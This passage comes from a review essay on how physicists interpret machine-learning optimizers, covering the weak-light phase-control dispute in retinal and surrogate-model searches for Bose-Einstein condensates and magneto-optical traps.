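where E(ω) = a(ω) exp[iφ(ω)] is the field at frequency ω, with strength a and phase φ, and G describes the molecules and the detector. Delaying the pulse by a time τ multiplies each contribution by exp[i(ω₁ − ω₂)τ]. But if the amount of product has settled to a constant, a small delay can't change S for any pulse, so only pairs with ω₁ = ω₂ can contribute. This leaves

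S = ∫ g(ω) |E(ω)|² dω = ∫ g(ω) a(ω)² dω,

and the phase has dropped out. The energy that the sample absorbs obeys a formula of the same kind. Joffre's lecture slides for École Polytechnique cite a 1989 proof by Paul Brumer and Moshe Shapiro, whose title asked whether this sort of control was "an emperor without clothes".

The derivation needs two main assumptions. The excitation must be linear, meaning each molecule responds to one photon and doubling the light doubles the product. The process must also be stationary, meaning nothing depends on when the pulse arrives and the product has stopped changing by the time of the measurement. The second condition seemed to hold because Prokhorenko and colleagues found a constant signal from 20 to 600 picoseconds after the pulse.

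The formula also casts doubt on more of the result than the 5 to 7 percent that depended on phase. At each color, g is the absorption multiplied by the yield. If the yield is 65 percent at every color, any mixture of colors must also give 65 percent. The group's test with narrow-band pulses therefore conflicts with the whole 20 percent effect, unless the yield varies between colors too close together for pulses 8 nanometers wide to distinguish.

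Prokhorenko and colleagues defended their result in a reply published with the comment. They had anticipated the objection in their original article. They accepted that an isolated molecule should generally be insensitive to phase in weak light, but pointed out that retinal sits inside a protein that exchanges energy with it and disturbs its vibrations. The group had also reported phase effects in weak light for dye molecules in a solvent. Theorists then began to study whether a molecule's surroundings could make such control possible.

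### Comparing two copies of each pulse

Liebel and Kukura (2016), in *Lack of evidence for phase-only control of retinal photoisomerization*, designed a new test to account for flaws in the apparatus that a learning algorithm can exploit. An algorithm that changes the colors of a pulse also changes how much light the sample absorbs, which the experimenter has to correct for. Any error in the correction, or a slight movement of the beam, can raise the algorithm's score without affecting the reaction.

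Liebel and Kukura split each shaped pulse into two copies. One went straight to the sample, while the other first passed through 8 centimeters of glass, which stretched it to about 2 picoseconds. Both copies had nearly the same colors, so the sample should have absorbed nearly the same fraction of each. They scored each pulse by the ratio of the two product signals. In a trial with a dye, random changes to the color strengths moved the raw signal by about 20 percent, but the ratio varied by only 1.2 percent.

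Liebel and Kukura also checked that their algorithm could find control where it was known to exist. In strong light, the best and worst pulses it found differed by about 30 percent in how well they excited the dye. In weak light, 56 searches on the same dye produced average drifts of 0.2 percent upward and 0.4 percent downward. They attributed these drifts to small mismatches between the two channels, which the algorithm had exploited.

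They then searched for control in three proteins that contain retinal: bacteriorhodopsin, rhodopsin from the eye, and isorhodopsin, in which retinal starts in a different shape. Retinal stays excited for about 600 femtoseconds in bacteriorhodopsin, 200 in isorhodopsin and 70 in rhodopsin. If fast decay made phase control possible, the size of the effect should have differed among the three proteins.

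| Protein | Searches | Scatter of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteriorhodopsin | 20 | 1.9% |
| Rhodopsin | 10 | 3.0% |
| Isorhodopsin | 6 | 3.9% |

None of the searches found control beyond the measurement error. The result for bacteriorhodopsin is the most informative because that protein had the most searches and the least noise, and the laser covered its main absorption band better than those of the other two.

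This null result is best compared with the 5 to 7 percent from 2006, not the 20 percent. Liebel and Kukura divided each score by the score of a pulse with the same color strengths and no added phases, which would have removed any effect of the strengths alone. A phase effect of 5 percent should still have shown up in bacteriorhodopsin, particularly in averages over whole generations. Their method would miss an effect that was the same for the stretched and unstretched copies, but such an effect would not fit the proposed mechanism, which depends on timing within a few hundred femtoseconds.

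Other experiments gave a different result. The review *Implications of short time scale dynamics on long time processes* describes a repeat of the 2006 experiment by Wolf's group. The repeat used a different algorithm and pulse shaper and changed only the phases. The yield varied by 6 percent, and at the lowest light levels the best pulse was again a train and the worst a short burst. The review presents this as full confirmation, but it also reports that the yield for a given set of phases depended significantly on the light's intensity, which suggests that the response was not linear over the whole range.

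### Could the surroundings make control possible?

In an isolated molecule, two pulses with the same colors but different phases can set off different motions, but the molecule keeps swinging between its shapes and the difference averages out. Surroundings that drain energy quickly might stop the motion before that happens. *Control by decoherence* (Katz, Ratner and Kosloff, 2010) found in a simplified model that such energy loss allowed phases to control which of two excited states a molecule ended up in. *Mechanisms in Environmentally-Assisted One-photon Phase Control* (Pachón and Brumer, 2013) calculated that the effect was greater when the surroundings retained some memory of the molecule's earlier motion.

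In *One-photon phase control of cis-trans isomerization in retinal*, Arango and Brumer (2013) simulated retinal with one twisting motion and 25 other vibrations. They compared two pulses with the same colors in opposite orders, and the amount of one excited product differed throughout the simulation of about 2 picoseconds. The amount of product grew in proportion to the light's intensity, which they took as a sign of one-photon control.

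*On Weak-Field (One-Photon) Coherent Control of Photoisomerization* (Dey and Henriksen, 2020) estimated the final yield with a smaller model, which followed one twisting motion and one vibration and represented the surroundings as friction. With strong friction and pulses stretched to 200 femtoseconds, the phases changed the yield by about 5 percent. Weak friction or shorter pulses gave no systematic effect.

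That is close to the size of the phase effect reported in 2006, but the model supports it only weakly. Dey and Henriksen modeled a generic molecule and did not try to reproduce retinal exactly. Their friction also depends on the average velocity of the molecule's whole quantum wave, so it differs between pulses, while the derivation above assumes that G is the same for every pulse. The 5 percent may therefore come from how the model approximates friction rather than from anything a real protein does.

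Other calculations are evidence against control. In *The Scaling of Weak Field Phase-Only Control in Markovian Dynamics*, Am-Shallem and Kosloff (2014) proved that when a molecule's surroundings keep no memory, the number of excited molecules depends on the phases only through a term that grows with the square of the intensity. That term's share of the total disappears as the light gets weaker. The proof does not directly cover which shape the molecules take after they are excited.

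Lavigne and Brumer extended the argument to the final product and to surroundings of any kind, with or without memory. They objected to the idea that the surroundings could act like a second laser pulse that stops the motion at the right moment. An experimenter chooses when a second pulse arrives, but the surroundings can drain energy at any time. For a nearly constant signal, they calculated that

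phase-dependent share ≤ (length of the pulse) / (time over which the effect lasts).

The 2006 pulses lasted less than 2 picoseconds and the effect lasted at least 400 picoseconds, so the limit is about 0.5 percent. Lavigne and Brumer put the reported phase effect at 2 to 4 percent, which is lower than the figure in the original article but well above the limit. The friction model does not clearly exceed its limit, which is about 10 percent for a 200-femtosecond pulse followed for 2 picoseconds. Lavigne and Brumer also reinterpreted the 2013 retinal simulation, which Brumer had co-written, and concluded that its light was strong enough for effects involving several photons.

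### Using the theorem to choose measurements

The theorem provides a check on physical plausibility, but it can't show whether the 2006 measurements were right. If the effect is real, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false in that experiment, and physicists can test most of these assumptions separately. Lavigne and Brumer list what to change in the experiment and what should happen if each assumption holds.

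| Assumption | What to change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The pulse's arrival time does not matter | Delay of the shaped pulse | The signal shifts by the same delay |
| Every repetition starts afresh | Number of pulses per second | The signal changes in proportion |
| The shaped pulse acts through one photon per molecule | Intensity of the shaped pulse | The signal changes in proportion |
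| The measuring pulse does not add effects of its own | Intensity of the measuring pulse | The signal changes in proportion |
| Molecules act independently | Concentration of the sample | The signal changes in proportion |
| Shaping does not move or distort the beam | Position of the measurement | No change |

The test with the shaped pulse's intensity can mislead, because absorption can look linear when the controlled quantity is not. Even if only 2 percent of the molecules are excited, those molecules produce the entire signal, and a second photon may have affected 2 percent of them. Prokhorenko and colleagues estimated that two-photon processes contributed about 1 percent of their signal. Liebel and Kukura suspect a larger share, because the new isomer's red absorption partly cancels the old isomer's lost absorption, so the signal can be small even when many molecules are excited. *Experimental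 and numerical investigation of a phase-only control mechanism* describes a similar case, in which the excitation was in the linear regime but the control effect grew nonlinearly with pulse energy. In its model, the effect came from light that first excited the molecules and then returned some of them to the ground state, with no sign of one-photon control.

A two-photon explanation does not easily account for one part of the 2006 data, however. The share of the signal due to a second photon should fall in proportion to the intensity, so a 20 percent effect at 16 nanojoules should shrink to little more than 1 percent at 1 nanojoule. Prokhorenko and colleagues still saw a strong dependence on pulse shape below 1 nanojoule. An alignment error could produce this result. If shaping a pulse slightly moved the part of the sample it excited, the measuring pulse would miss some of the product at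 every intensity, while the total number of absorbed photons stayed the same. Moving the measuring spot would test for this error.

Physicists still disagree about whether the phases of weak light change retinal's yield. The 2006 experiment and the repeat by Wolf's group found an effect of several percent, but Liebel and Kukura found none in an apparatus that should have detected it. According to most of the theory, a second photon or an experimental error is a more likely explanation than true one-photon control. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by using two pulses with identical colors but different phases, and measuring how the difference in yield changes as the light is dimmed and the measuring spot is moved.

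## Bose-Einstein condensates: testing the optimizer's own model of the experiment

The laser chemists mostly worked out which parts of a pulse mattered after the search had ended. An optimizer with a surrogate model may shorten this work, because it estimates how the score depends on every setting while it searches. If the estimate is right, physicists can use it to see which settings matter. But an optimizer can find an excellent solution with a poor estimate, so the model needs to be tested separately. Physicists who make Bose-Einstein condensates have run some unusually clear tests of such models.

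### Cooling atoms by evaporation

A Bose-Einstein condensate is a gas in which a large share of the atoms occupy the same lowest-energy quantum state. Physicists first made one from a dilute gas in 1995. The gas typically has to be cooled to tens of nanokelvin (billionths of a degree above absolute zero). Laser cooling usually leaves it too hot, so most experiments finish with evaporative cooling. A trap made of laser light or magnetic fields holds the atoms, and the experimenter gradually lowers the energy they need to escape. The most energetic atoms leave, and the rest collide, redistribute their energy and settle at a lower temperature.

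Choosing how fast to lower the walls is difficult. If they drop too quickly, the atoms have no time to share their energy, and the experimenter loses many atoms for little cooling. If they drop too slowly, atoms are lost in other ways, such as through collisions with stray gas in the vacuum chamber.

Physicists track progress by the phase-space density, which is roughly the number of atoms in a volume the size of one atom's quantum wave. A condensate forms when this number reaches about 2.6. To check for one, they switch off the trap, let the cloud expand and photograph its shadow. A condensate shows up as a dense core inside a broader cloud of warmer atoms.

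### How the model predicts an untried setting

Wigley, Everitt and colleagues (2015), in *Fast machine-learning online optimization of ultra-cold-atom experiments*, let an optimizer control the last stage of evaporation. Two crossed laser beams trapped rubidium atoms, and three ramps lowered the power of the beams. The standard recipe is an exponential decrease, which is close to the best choice when atoms collide only in pairs and nothing else removes them, but many real experiments don't meet those conditions. The group ran each set of ramps twice and scored it from photographs of the cloud. Sharper edges gave a better score, because a condensate has sharper edges than a warm cloud.

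The surrogate model was a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar settings have similar costs, and it expresses the similarity of two trials X and X′ as a correlation,

K(X, X′) = exp[−Σ (x_j − x′_j)² / h_j²],

where x_j is the value of setting j in the first trial, x′_j is its value in the second, and h_j is that setting's correlation length. K is 1 for identical settings and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The correlation length fixes how far a setting can move before an old trial stops being a useful guide.

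In an invented example, every setting runs from 0 to 1. The model starts from an average cost of 10, and one noise-free trial gives a cost of 6. If one setting is then moved by 0.2, the model predicts a cost of 10 + K(6 − 10), with an error bar √(1 − K²) times its size before the trial.

| | Correlation length 0.1 | Correlation length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| K after a move of 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Predicted cost | 9.9 | 6.2 |
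| Error bar, compared with no data | 100% | 28% |

The old trial gives almost no information about the new settings when the correlation length is short, but nearly determines the prediction when it is long. If the correlation length were 10, moving the setting across its whole range would still leave K at 0.99, so the setting would hardly matter. After many trials, the prediction combines all the measured costs, giving more weight to trials with similar settings.

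Nobody knows the correlation lengths in advance, so the program looks for those that make the measured costs most probable and refits them as data arrive. With few trials, several quite different sets of lengths can fit almost equally well. Wigley and colleagues therefore let the program keep up to 16 sets and average their predictions, giving the likelier sets more weight.

The program chooses the next trial by minimizing

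b M(X) − (1 − b) S(X),

where M is the predicted cost and S is the size of the error bar. When b is 0, it tries the settings about which the model is least certain. When b is 1, it tries the settings with the lowest predicted cost. The program sweeps b from 0 to 1 and then starts again, so it alternates between exploring and refining.

Wigley and colleagues also stopped each setting from moving more than 20 percent of its range from its last best value. Without this limit, a large jump almost always produced no atoms, and the program had to assign a fixed bad score, which didn't show which direction would improve the result. The limit doesn't permanently rule out any region, but the trials tend to gather around solutions that already work, so the model has little data about the rest.

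### A setting connected to nothing

Wigley and colleagues tested the model by giving the optimizer seven settings, one of which controlled nothing in the apparatus. The other six were the starting and ending values of the three ramps, which were straight lines in this test. After the search, the group plotted the predicted cost as each of several settings moved away from its best value. The cost changed sharply for the end points of two ramps and stayed nearly flat for the setting that controlled nothing, so the model had correctly identified the irrelevant setting from a small number of trials.

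The group then removed the seventh setting and searched again. The new search reached a higher-quality condensate much sooner. Wigley and colleagues explain that the program no longer used trials to test whether the useless setting mattered. But they compared only one search of each kind, so some of the improvement may have been luck. The flat prediction is better evidence that the model works, because the right answer was known beforehand.

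Researchers can also compare the real settings with a dummy setting. If a real setting appears no more important than the dummy, the search provides no evidence that it matters. But the test can't establish whether the model ranks the important settings correctly, or whether it would show that two settings can replace each other. The plotted curves also pass through the best point, so they might not show the effect of a setting that matters only away from that point.

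In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Copilot for Quantum Sensor* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2025), language models choose the search method, run the laser cooling of rubidium atoms and diagnose faults. To test the diagnosis, the group secretly fixed the intensity of the cooling light, a setting that normally matters, while the program went on requesting different values. In 50 trials spread evenly over the settings, the correlation between the requested intensity and the number of atoms fell by a factor of about 100, while the other correlations changed little. The diagnosis was less clear when the group halved the voltage that controls the magnetic field. The correlation for that voltage fell by more than a factor of ten, but so did the one for a laser frequency that was working normally.

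### Good solutions from poor models

Wigley and colleagues also ran a search with 16 settings, which allowed curved ramps and a variable total time. After 20 training trials, the optimizer needed 10 more to make a condensate, while a standard search method that builds no model needed 145. The surrogate model was much less successful as an explanation. The correlation lengths for the three most important settings, the end points of the ramps, converged quickly. Most of the others never converged, even after the program had found a condensate, so the group could not tell which settings mattered least.

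Part of the reason was computing time. With 16 settings, the program kept only the most likely set of correlation lengths, whereas it kept 16 sets in the test with the dummy setting. The version with 16 sets was still faster than the standard method, but by a smaller margin. Physicists may therefore have to choose between finding a good solution quickly and getting a model they can interpret.

An optimizer can succeed with a poor model because the model only has to guide it toward better settings; it can be inaccurate for settings the optimizer will never use. *Physics-informed Bayesian optimization of high-order harmonic generation in gases* (2026) shows this in a simulation of laser light passing through a gas cell, where the models could be checked against a complete map of scores. Five versions of the search varied the gas pressure and cell length, representing them either directly or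 as combinations such as their product and ratio. All five found similarly good settings within 60 trials, but their surrogate models differed substantially in how well they matched the full map. The most accurate model used the logarithms of the product and ratio.

Geng, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient production of sodium Bose-Einstein condensates in a hybrid trap*, avoided the problem by measuring the effects of the settings separately. Their Gaussian-process searches had too few trials to show how the settings worked together. They therefore took a good operating point, made small random changes around it and fitted the cost with

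C ≈ A + Σ B_i Δx_i + Σ C_ij Δx_i Δx_j,

where Δx_i is the change in setting i. The terms in C_ij for two different settings measure their interaction, which single removals fail to show.

Many of the interactions had plausible physical explanations. The magnetic fields in two successive cooling stages interacted strongly because the coils respond slowly, so the first stage affects the second. The laser frequencies in those stages interacted only weakly because they control different processes. Geng and colleagues used the measurements to decide which settings to optimize together. The results hold only near the chosen operating point, but they come from trials designed to measure interactions rather than from an optimizer's trials, which are chosen to improve the score.

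### Three algorithms on one apparatus

The choice of algorithm affects what physicists find and how much they can learn from it. *Applying machine learning optimization methods to the production of a quantum gas* (Barker, Style and colleagues, 2020) compared three algorithms on the same rubidium apparatus in Oxford. Each algorithm tuned 35 evaporation settings, starting from random values that produced no visible atoms.

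One algorithm used a Gaussian process as its surrogate model, and another used a neural network. The third, differential evolution, builds no model. It combines and alters earlier settings, and keeps a new combination if it scores better than the one it would replace.

| Algorithm | Trials to first sign of a condensate | Trials to convergence | Atoms in the final condensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 14 | 47 | 380,000 |
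| Neural network | 75 | 117 | 320,000 |
| Differential evolution | 156 | Not within the limit of about 180 | – |

The trial counts for the Gaussian process and the neural network leave out 70 training trials chosen by differential evolution. With those included, the Gaussian process needed 84 trials to produce a condensate, far fewer than the neural network, which needed 145, or differential evolution, which needed slightly more. Barker and colleagues ran each algorithm once, so the small gap between the neural network and differential evolution means little.

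Settings that the laboratory had tuned by hand over many years produced a condensate of 110,000 atoms. Both surrogate-model searches roughly tripled that number and ended with very similar settings. This agreement makes it less likely that the solution reflects a quirk of one algorithm, although all the searches had the same limits on their settings.

Barker and colleagues then used the fitted correlation lengths to find the sensitive settings. They set a generous threshold, counting a setting as sensitive if moving it across its whole range would lower the correlation K to about 0.93 or less. Several of the most sensitive settings made physical sense. For example, the final radio frequency and the final strength of the trap's magnetic field together determine how many atoms the last cut removes.

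The group had always made the rotating part of the trap's magnetic field trace a circle because they expected that to work best, so they were surprised when the optimizer chose an ellipse. The objective was highly sensitive to the ellipse's shape in some stages. The group had measured a slight misalignment in the field's axis of rotation from the position of the atoms in two different traps. They suggest that the elliptical field compensates for the misalignment or damps the sloshing that it causes. This explanation is still a hypothesis. If it is correct, the best field should become more nearly circular once the coils are aligned, which would be fairly easy to test.

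Barker and colleagues used the sensitivity ranking to choose which settings to optimize. They fixed the insensitive settings at the best values already found and optimized the 18 sensitive ones, which covered both laser cooling and evaporation. After 36 training trials, the program needed only 12 more to make a condensate, and the final one contained 450,000 atoms. The ranking was therefore good enough to simplify the search. This doesn't show that the other settings could take any value, because the group had fixed them at values known to work.

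A very sensitive setting can also be a warning, because if the best score depends on an extremely precise value, a slight drift in the apparatus will ruin it. Barker and colleagues considered modeling the variation between repeated runs as well as the average score, but chose not to, to keep the searches short. They observed that the new settings were no less stable than the hand-tuned ones.

### A limit outside the optimizer's control

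Surrogate models can only describe the settings that physicists include in the search. Experiments with thulium, a strongly magnetic metal, show how a search can still point to something outside those settings.

Davletov, Tsyganok and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning for Achieving Bose-Einstein Condensation of Thulium Atoms*, used a Gaussian-process search after tuning by hand had failed to produce a condensate. Their score was the efficiency of evaporation,

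γ = ln(D/D₀) / ln(N₀/N),

where D₀ and N₀ are the phase-space density and number of atoms at the start, and D and N are the values at the end. Hand tuning reached 0.78 and the optimizer reached about 1.6. The difference is larger than it looks. The experiment started with about 6 million atoms at a phase-space density of 0.000023. At an efficiency of 1.6 throughout, about 4,000 atoms would remain when the density reached 2.6. At 0.78, only two would.

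Davletov and colleagues looked for evidence of a condensate beyond the high score. The cloud had the expected dense core and expanded unevenly, as a condensate should. Frequent collisions can also produce both signs, so the group calculated the collision rate and found it too low to explain them. They also checked that the condensed share of the atoms rose as the temperature fell, in line with theory. In a transfer test, the same ramps produced condensates over fairly wide ranges of magnetic field, though not at every field the group tried.

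Kumpilov, Pershin and colleagues later cooled thulium in a trap made with a different laser (*Inspiration from machine learning on example of optimization of the Bose-Einstein condensate*, 2023). The optimizer controlled the power of two beams, while the magnetic field stayed at 3.91 gauss. In an early search, where each evaporation lasted 11.8 seconds, the best ramps reached the limits the group had set, and no condensate formed. The group took this to mean that the evaporation needed more time. When they extended it to 14 seconds, the ramps no longer reached the limits and the phase-space density tripled to about 0.1, and at 16.8 seconds the gas condensed.

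The first search at this length, which varied only the last part of the evaporation, stalled at about 20,000 condensed atoms. Letting the optimizer vary the whole sequence didn't increase the number, and neither did letting it choose the total duration. A local optimum would have been the most likely explanation after one search, but three searches ending at the same number made it more plausible that something outside the chosen settings was limiting the result.

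From one search to the next, more atoms were present just before the gas condensed, but the condensate did not grow. Something seemed to remove atoms mainly once the condensate had begun to form. Kumpilov and colleagues suspected three-body recombination, in which three atoms meet, two bind into a molecule, and the energy released usually throws all three out of the trap. Such meetings become much more frequent as the gas gets denser, and a condensate is much denser than the cloud around it.

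Three-body losses can increase strongly at certain magnetic field values, called Feshbach resonances, where colliding atoms can briefly bind together, which changes how they interact. Thulium has many such resonances. Some are strong only in warmer gas, but the group thought they might still cause losses in a cold gas if it was dense enough. No calculation supported this idea, which they describe as "a pure guess inspired by the optimization behavior".

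They tested the guess by rerunning the optimizer at magnetic fields away from the known resonances. At 4.80 gauss, the number of condensed atoms rose well above the old limit, and the best result in the study was about 40,000 atoms. The number depended strongly on the field, so the optimizer had indeed been working under a limit it could not remove.

The experiment gives weaker evidence that three-body losses caused the limit. Changing the magnetic field also changes the ordinary collisions between pairs of atoms, on which evaporation depends. At 4.80 gauss, evaporation was more efficient in the crossed beams, and more atoms were present just before the gas condensed. Some of the gain therefore came before the stage when the suspected losses should have been greatest. Measuring the three-body loss rate at both fields would show how much these losses contributed.

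Kumpilov and colleagues later found a published prediction that three-body losses would limit rubidium condensates in the same way. The predicted decay curve matched the decay of their thulium condensate only after they multiplied the curve's horizontal scale by 0.34 and its vertical scale by 0.130. The match supports the predicted general shape of the decay, but not its speed or size. Other groups had already seen three-body losses limit rubidium and sodium condensates. The review *Machine learning applications in cold atom quantum simulators* credits the optimization with revealing a "previously unrecognized bottleneck". This gives the optimizer too much credit, because it established that there was a limit, but the physicists proposed the cause and found the remedy.

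### Interpreting a learned cooling sequence

Physicists can also try to explain a sequence by following what happens to the atoms during it. In *Machine-learning-accelerated Bose-Einstein condensation* (2022), Vendeiro, Ramette and colleagues used an optimizer with a neural-network surrogate to make a rubidium condensate in 575 milliseconds. The ramps went up and down in ways that made little sense by themselves, so the group measured the atoms at points along the sequence and calculated how often they collided and how fast they vibrated in the trap. The slower of these two rates limits how quickly the gas can cool.

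During the first part of the sequence, the collision rate rose until it approached the lowest vibration rate. The optimizer's settings then weakened the cooling light and kept the collision rate slightly below the vibration rates, because more collisions would have increased the losses caused by light without speeding up the cooling further. This account explains the general course of the sequence without explaining every bend in the ramps.

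Near the end of the 575-millisecond sequence, the power of the vertical beam rises suddenly and then falls. Vendeiro and colleagues suggest that this gathers atoms into the center of the trap. A separate search on the same apparatus, which optimized 55 settings from scratch, produced a similar condensate in 650 milliseconds without the sudden rise and fall. This feature is therefore not necessary for forming a condensate, though it may save time.

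Min, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preparation of Fermionic Superfluids in an Optical Dipole Trap*, used reinforcement learning to cool lithium atoms, which form pairs that can condense. Their half-second ramp lowers the laser power slowly at first, then quickly with several pauses, and spends more than half of its time removing the last 2 percent of the power. They propose that the pauses let the atoms share their energy and that the slow ending gives the gas time to adjust near the transition, where it responds slowly. Both ideas are reasonable, but the group did not test them by removing the pauses or shortening the ending.

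The comparison with an ordinary exponential ramp gives some indirect support to the idea that the learned ramp helps mainly by giving the atoms enough time to share their energy. The learned ramp scored 130 percent higher when evaporation lasted half a second, but only 19 percent higher when it lasted two seconds. If the idea is right, the advantage should shrink when every ramp has more time. The same pattern could also appear if the exponential ramp was poorly tuned for the shorter time.

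Physicists may also explain one version of a trained policy but use another in the experiment. The force map that Peters and colleagues used to explain the faster cooling of their single cesium atom describes a network trained only in simulation. The network that cooled the real atom was trained further on the apparatus. When the group compared both in simulation, the second network scored lower on cooling, 0.67 against 0.87, though it still beat the standard controller's 0.48. The two networks evidently behave differently, so the force map may not fully explain the one used in the experiment.

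## A magneto-optical trap with 63 settings: a better result its authors could not explain

Most of the groups that made condensates could explain at least the main features of their optimizers' sequences. In *Multiparameter optimisation of a magneto-optical trap using deep learning* (2018), Tranter, Slatyer and colleagues reported a control strategy but could only guess why it worked. With it, a cloud of cold rubidium atoms absorbed light nearly twice as strongly as with their best human design.

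### Compressing a cloud of atoms

A magneto-optical trap collects atoms from a thin gas and cools them. Three pairs of opposing laser beams cross at a point where the magnetic field is zero. The light's frequency is slightly below the one the atoms absorb best. An atom moving toward a beam meets light shifted closer to that frequency, so it absorbs more from that beam and slows down. Away from the center, the magnetic field makes the atom absorb more from the beam that pushes it back. Occasionally an atom drops into a dark state, where it no longer absorbs the cooling light, and a second laser, the repump, returns it to the cycle.

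Tranter and colleagues used a cloud 5 centimeters long, with about 10 billion atoms, for experiments on quantum memories. These store a pulse of light in the atoms and release it later, so they need a cloud that absorbs strongly. The usual measure is the optical depth, OD. For light whose frequency differs by Δ from the atoms' resonance,

transmitted fraction = exp[−OD · (γ²/4) / (Δ² + γ²/4)],

where γ is the width of the absorption line. At resonance this is simply exp(−OD).

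Just before using the cloud, physicists compress it for about 20 milliseconds. They usually raise the magnetic field smoothly, which squeezes the atoms together, and shift the repump laser off resonance, which leaves more atoms in the dark state. Atoms that scatter light push their neighbors apart, so dark atoms can pack more tightly. In a related experiment in the same laboratory, Vernaz-Gris, Tranter and colleagues (*High-performance Raman memory with spatio-temporal reversal*, 2018) let an optimizer tune this stage but allowed only straight ramps for the magnetic field and repump frequency.

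### A search with three neural networks

Tranter and colleagues removed that restriction. They divided the compression into 21 steps of 1 millisecond and let the optimizer set the magnetic field, cooling frequency and repump frequency separately in each step, for a total of 63 settings. A Gaussian process, the kind of surrogate model Wigley and colleagues had tested with an unconnected setting, would have been slow because its fitting time grows with the cube of the number of trials.

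The group instead used three neural networks as the surrogate. It trained all three on the same trials but started them from different random weights, so their recommended settings could differ. This helped the search avoid getting stuck.

Differential evolution chose the settings for the first 126 runs. After that, each of the three networks in turn proposed the settings it predicted to be best, differential evolution proposed a fourth set, and the networks learned from all four results. The group recorded 577 of these further runs. Each set took about 10 seconds to test because the trap had to refill and settle, so a search lasted about two hours.

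The best human design reached an optical depth of 535 ± 8, and the optimizer's solution reached 970 ± 20. The human design used smooth ramps, while the optimizer's settings jumped between the limits of the equipment from one millisecond to the next. Tranter and colleagues wrote that these settings "seem to defy physical intuition". They speculated that the jumps might release and recapture the atoms, as other physicists had seen in traps made of standing light waves, but they did not test this. They had suggested in the abstract of their preprint that the result might lead to a new understanding of cooling and trapping, but the published abstract does not include this suggestion.

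### Checking the gain

The optimizer increased optical depth indirectly, by minimizing the amount of probe light that reached a detector after passing along the cloud, corrected for changes in laser power. Light at resonance could not have distinguished the human design from the optimizer's, since exp(−535) and exp(−970) are both practically zero. The group therefore tuned the probe 90 megahertz away from resonance, where the formula gives a transmission of roughly 60 percent for the human design and 40 percent for the optimizer's.

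This measurement was quick, but a low reading shows only that little light arrived. After the search, Tranter and colleagues measured the absorption of both clouds over a wide range of probe frequencies, ten times at each frequency, and the results agreed well with the formula. The advantage was therefore not limited to the frequency used in the search. But the full curve came from the same kind of measurement along the same axis, so it could share some of the quick measurement's errors.

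The group worried from the start about one such error. A dense cloud bends light like a lens. If some of the bent light missed the detector, the cost would fall even though the atoms had absorbed no more, and the optimizer might favor clouds that bend light well. The group called this "gaming" of the cost function. To prevent it, they used large optics to collect the deflected light and, partly for the same reason, kept the probe far from resonance. They did not report how much light still missed the detector. The full curve gives some further reassurance. Far from resonance, bending weakens more slowly than absorption, so a large loss from bending should have spoiled the curve's match with the formula.

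The group also photographed the clouds from the side, using a different beam and atomic transition. The optimizer's cloud was denser near the axis and more even along its length, with a halo of atoms around the top. A fault in the detector at the end of the cloud could not have produced this picture.

The images do not show how the learned sequence made the cloud denser. The trap ran twice a second and did not empty between cycles. The group scored each strategy after about ten cycles, once the optical depth had settled, so a sequence that lost fewer atoms in each cycle would score better even if it compressed them no more tightly. Running the human and learned sequences once each, on identical starting clouds, would separate the two effects.

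People tuned the smooth ramps used as the baseline, while a machine tuned the unrestricted ones, so the 81 percent gain could come from the jumps or from more thorough tuning. A machine search limited to smooth ramps, like the one Vernaz-Gris and colleagues ran, would have been the fairest comparison. The group also had not compared their algorithm with others, because each search took so long.

Anton, Henderson and colleagues later compared nine methods on a rubidium apparatus with up to 18 settings, and included random sampling as a baseline (*Review and experimental benchmarking of machine learning algorithms for efficient optimization*, 2023). They warn that one lucky reading can mislead a search that keeps moving toward its best score so far. One of the methods guards against this by remeasuring long-surviving solutions.

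Optical depth is also only part of what a quantum memory needs. Tranter and colleagues wanted a cloud that absorbed strongly without broadening the atoms' absorption lines, but did not report storing light in the new cloud.

### Five searches, five solutions

Tranter and colleagues ran four more searches over several days. Each found different settings, but the optical depths were all within a few percent of the best. The group first suspected that each solution suited the conditions on the day it was found, such as the room temperature or the supply of rubidium. If so, the solutions' ranking should have changed with the conditions. When the group retested them over four months, the best optical depth varied from day to day, but the ratios between the solutions' optical depths stayed constant.

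This makes it unlikely that daily conditions caused the differences, or that the best solution ranked first because of a lucky reading. It is good evidence that the strategies are reliable on this apparatus, but it does not show that they would work on another one, where the coils, beams and stray fields would differ.

The group then adjusted some of the settings around each solution by hand. The optical depth always fell, so they concluded that the solutions were separate local optima. But this test can miss a connection between them. If the result depends only on the sum of two settings, changing either one alone makes it worse, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount makes no difference. Two solutions that look like separate peaks could then lie on one ridge. The group's plots of the networks' predictions have the same weakness, because they vary one setting at a time.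 Measuring the optical depth at points between two solutions would be a better test, though it could still miss a curved ridge.

Whether or not the solutions are connected, their similar performance limits what physicists can learn from explaining just one sequence. They might find a reason for every jump in the best sequence, even though some of the jumps may be accidents of that particular search. If a jump is missing from the other four solutions, it isn't needed to reach an optical depth within a few percent of the best. It would make more sense to start with the features that all five solutions share, and then replace the learned values with a smooth ramp for one quantity at a time.

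Features shared by optimized solutions can also mislead. Vendeiro and colleagues optimized several one-second cooling sequences for different balances of atom number and temperature, and the results looked much alike. The similarity may come from the searches themselves, which all started from the same settings and could move only a limited distance at each step. An earlier search that Vendeiro and colleagues ran from scratch ended with a clearly different sequence. They suggest that the jagged ramps in their work and in that of Tranter and colleagues arise because a search can settle at random into any of many local optima. This may explain why the ramps look arbitrary, but it doesn't explain why the 63 settings beat the smooth design.

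The magnetic field at the atoms may also have changed more smoothly than the settings did, because a changing field induces electric currents in the surrounding material that oppose the change. Tranter and colleagues waited a millisecond after the compression for these currents to die away, which is as long as each step lasted. Anyone trying to explain the sequence would first need to measure the field at the atoms.

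### Giving the optimizer fewer choices

Later experiments used similar neural networks with fewer or simpler settings, and the solutions were often easier to interpret. In *Bose-Einstein condensation by polarization gradient laser cooling* (2023), Xu, Šumarac and colleagues loaded rubidium atoms into a microscopic laser trap. Their optimizer also used three networks, but it adjusted 27 settings and divided a 40-millisecond compression into only three periods. They allowed only one value for the trap's magnetic field strength because they expected induced currents to last about as long as the sequence.

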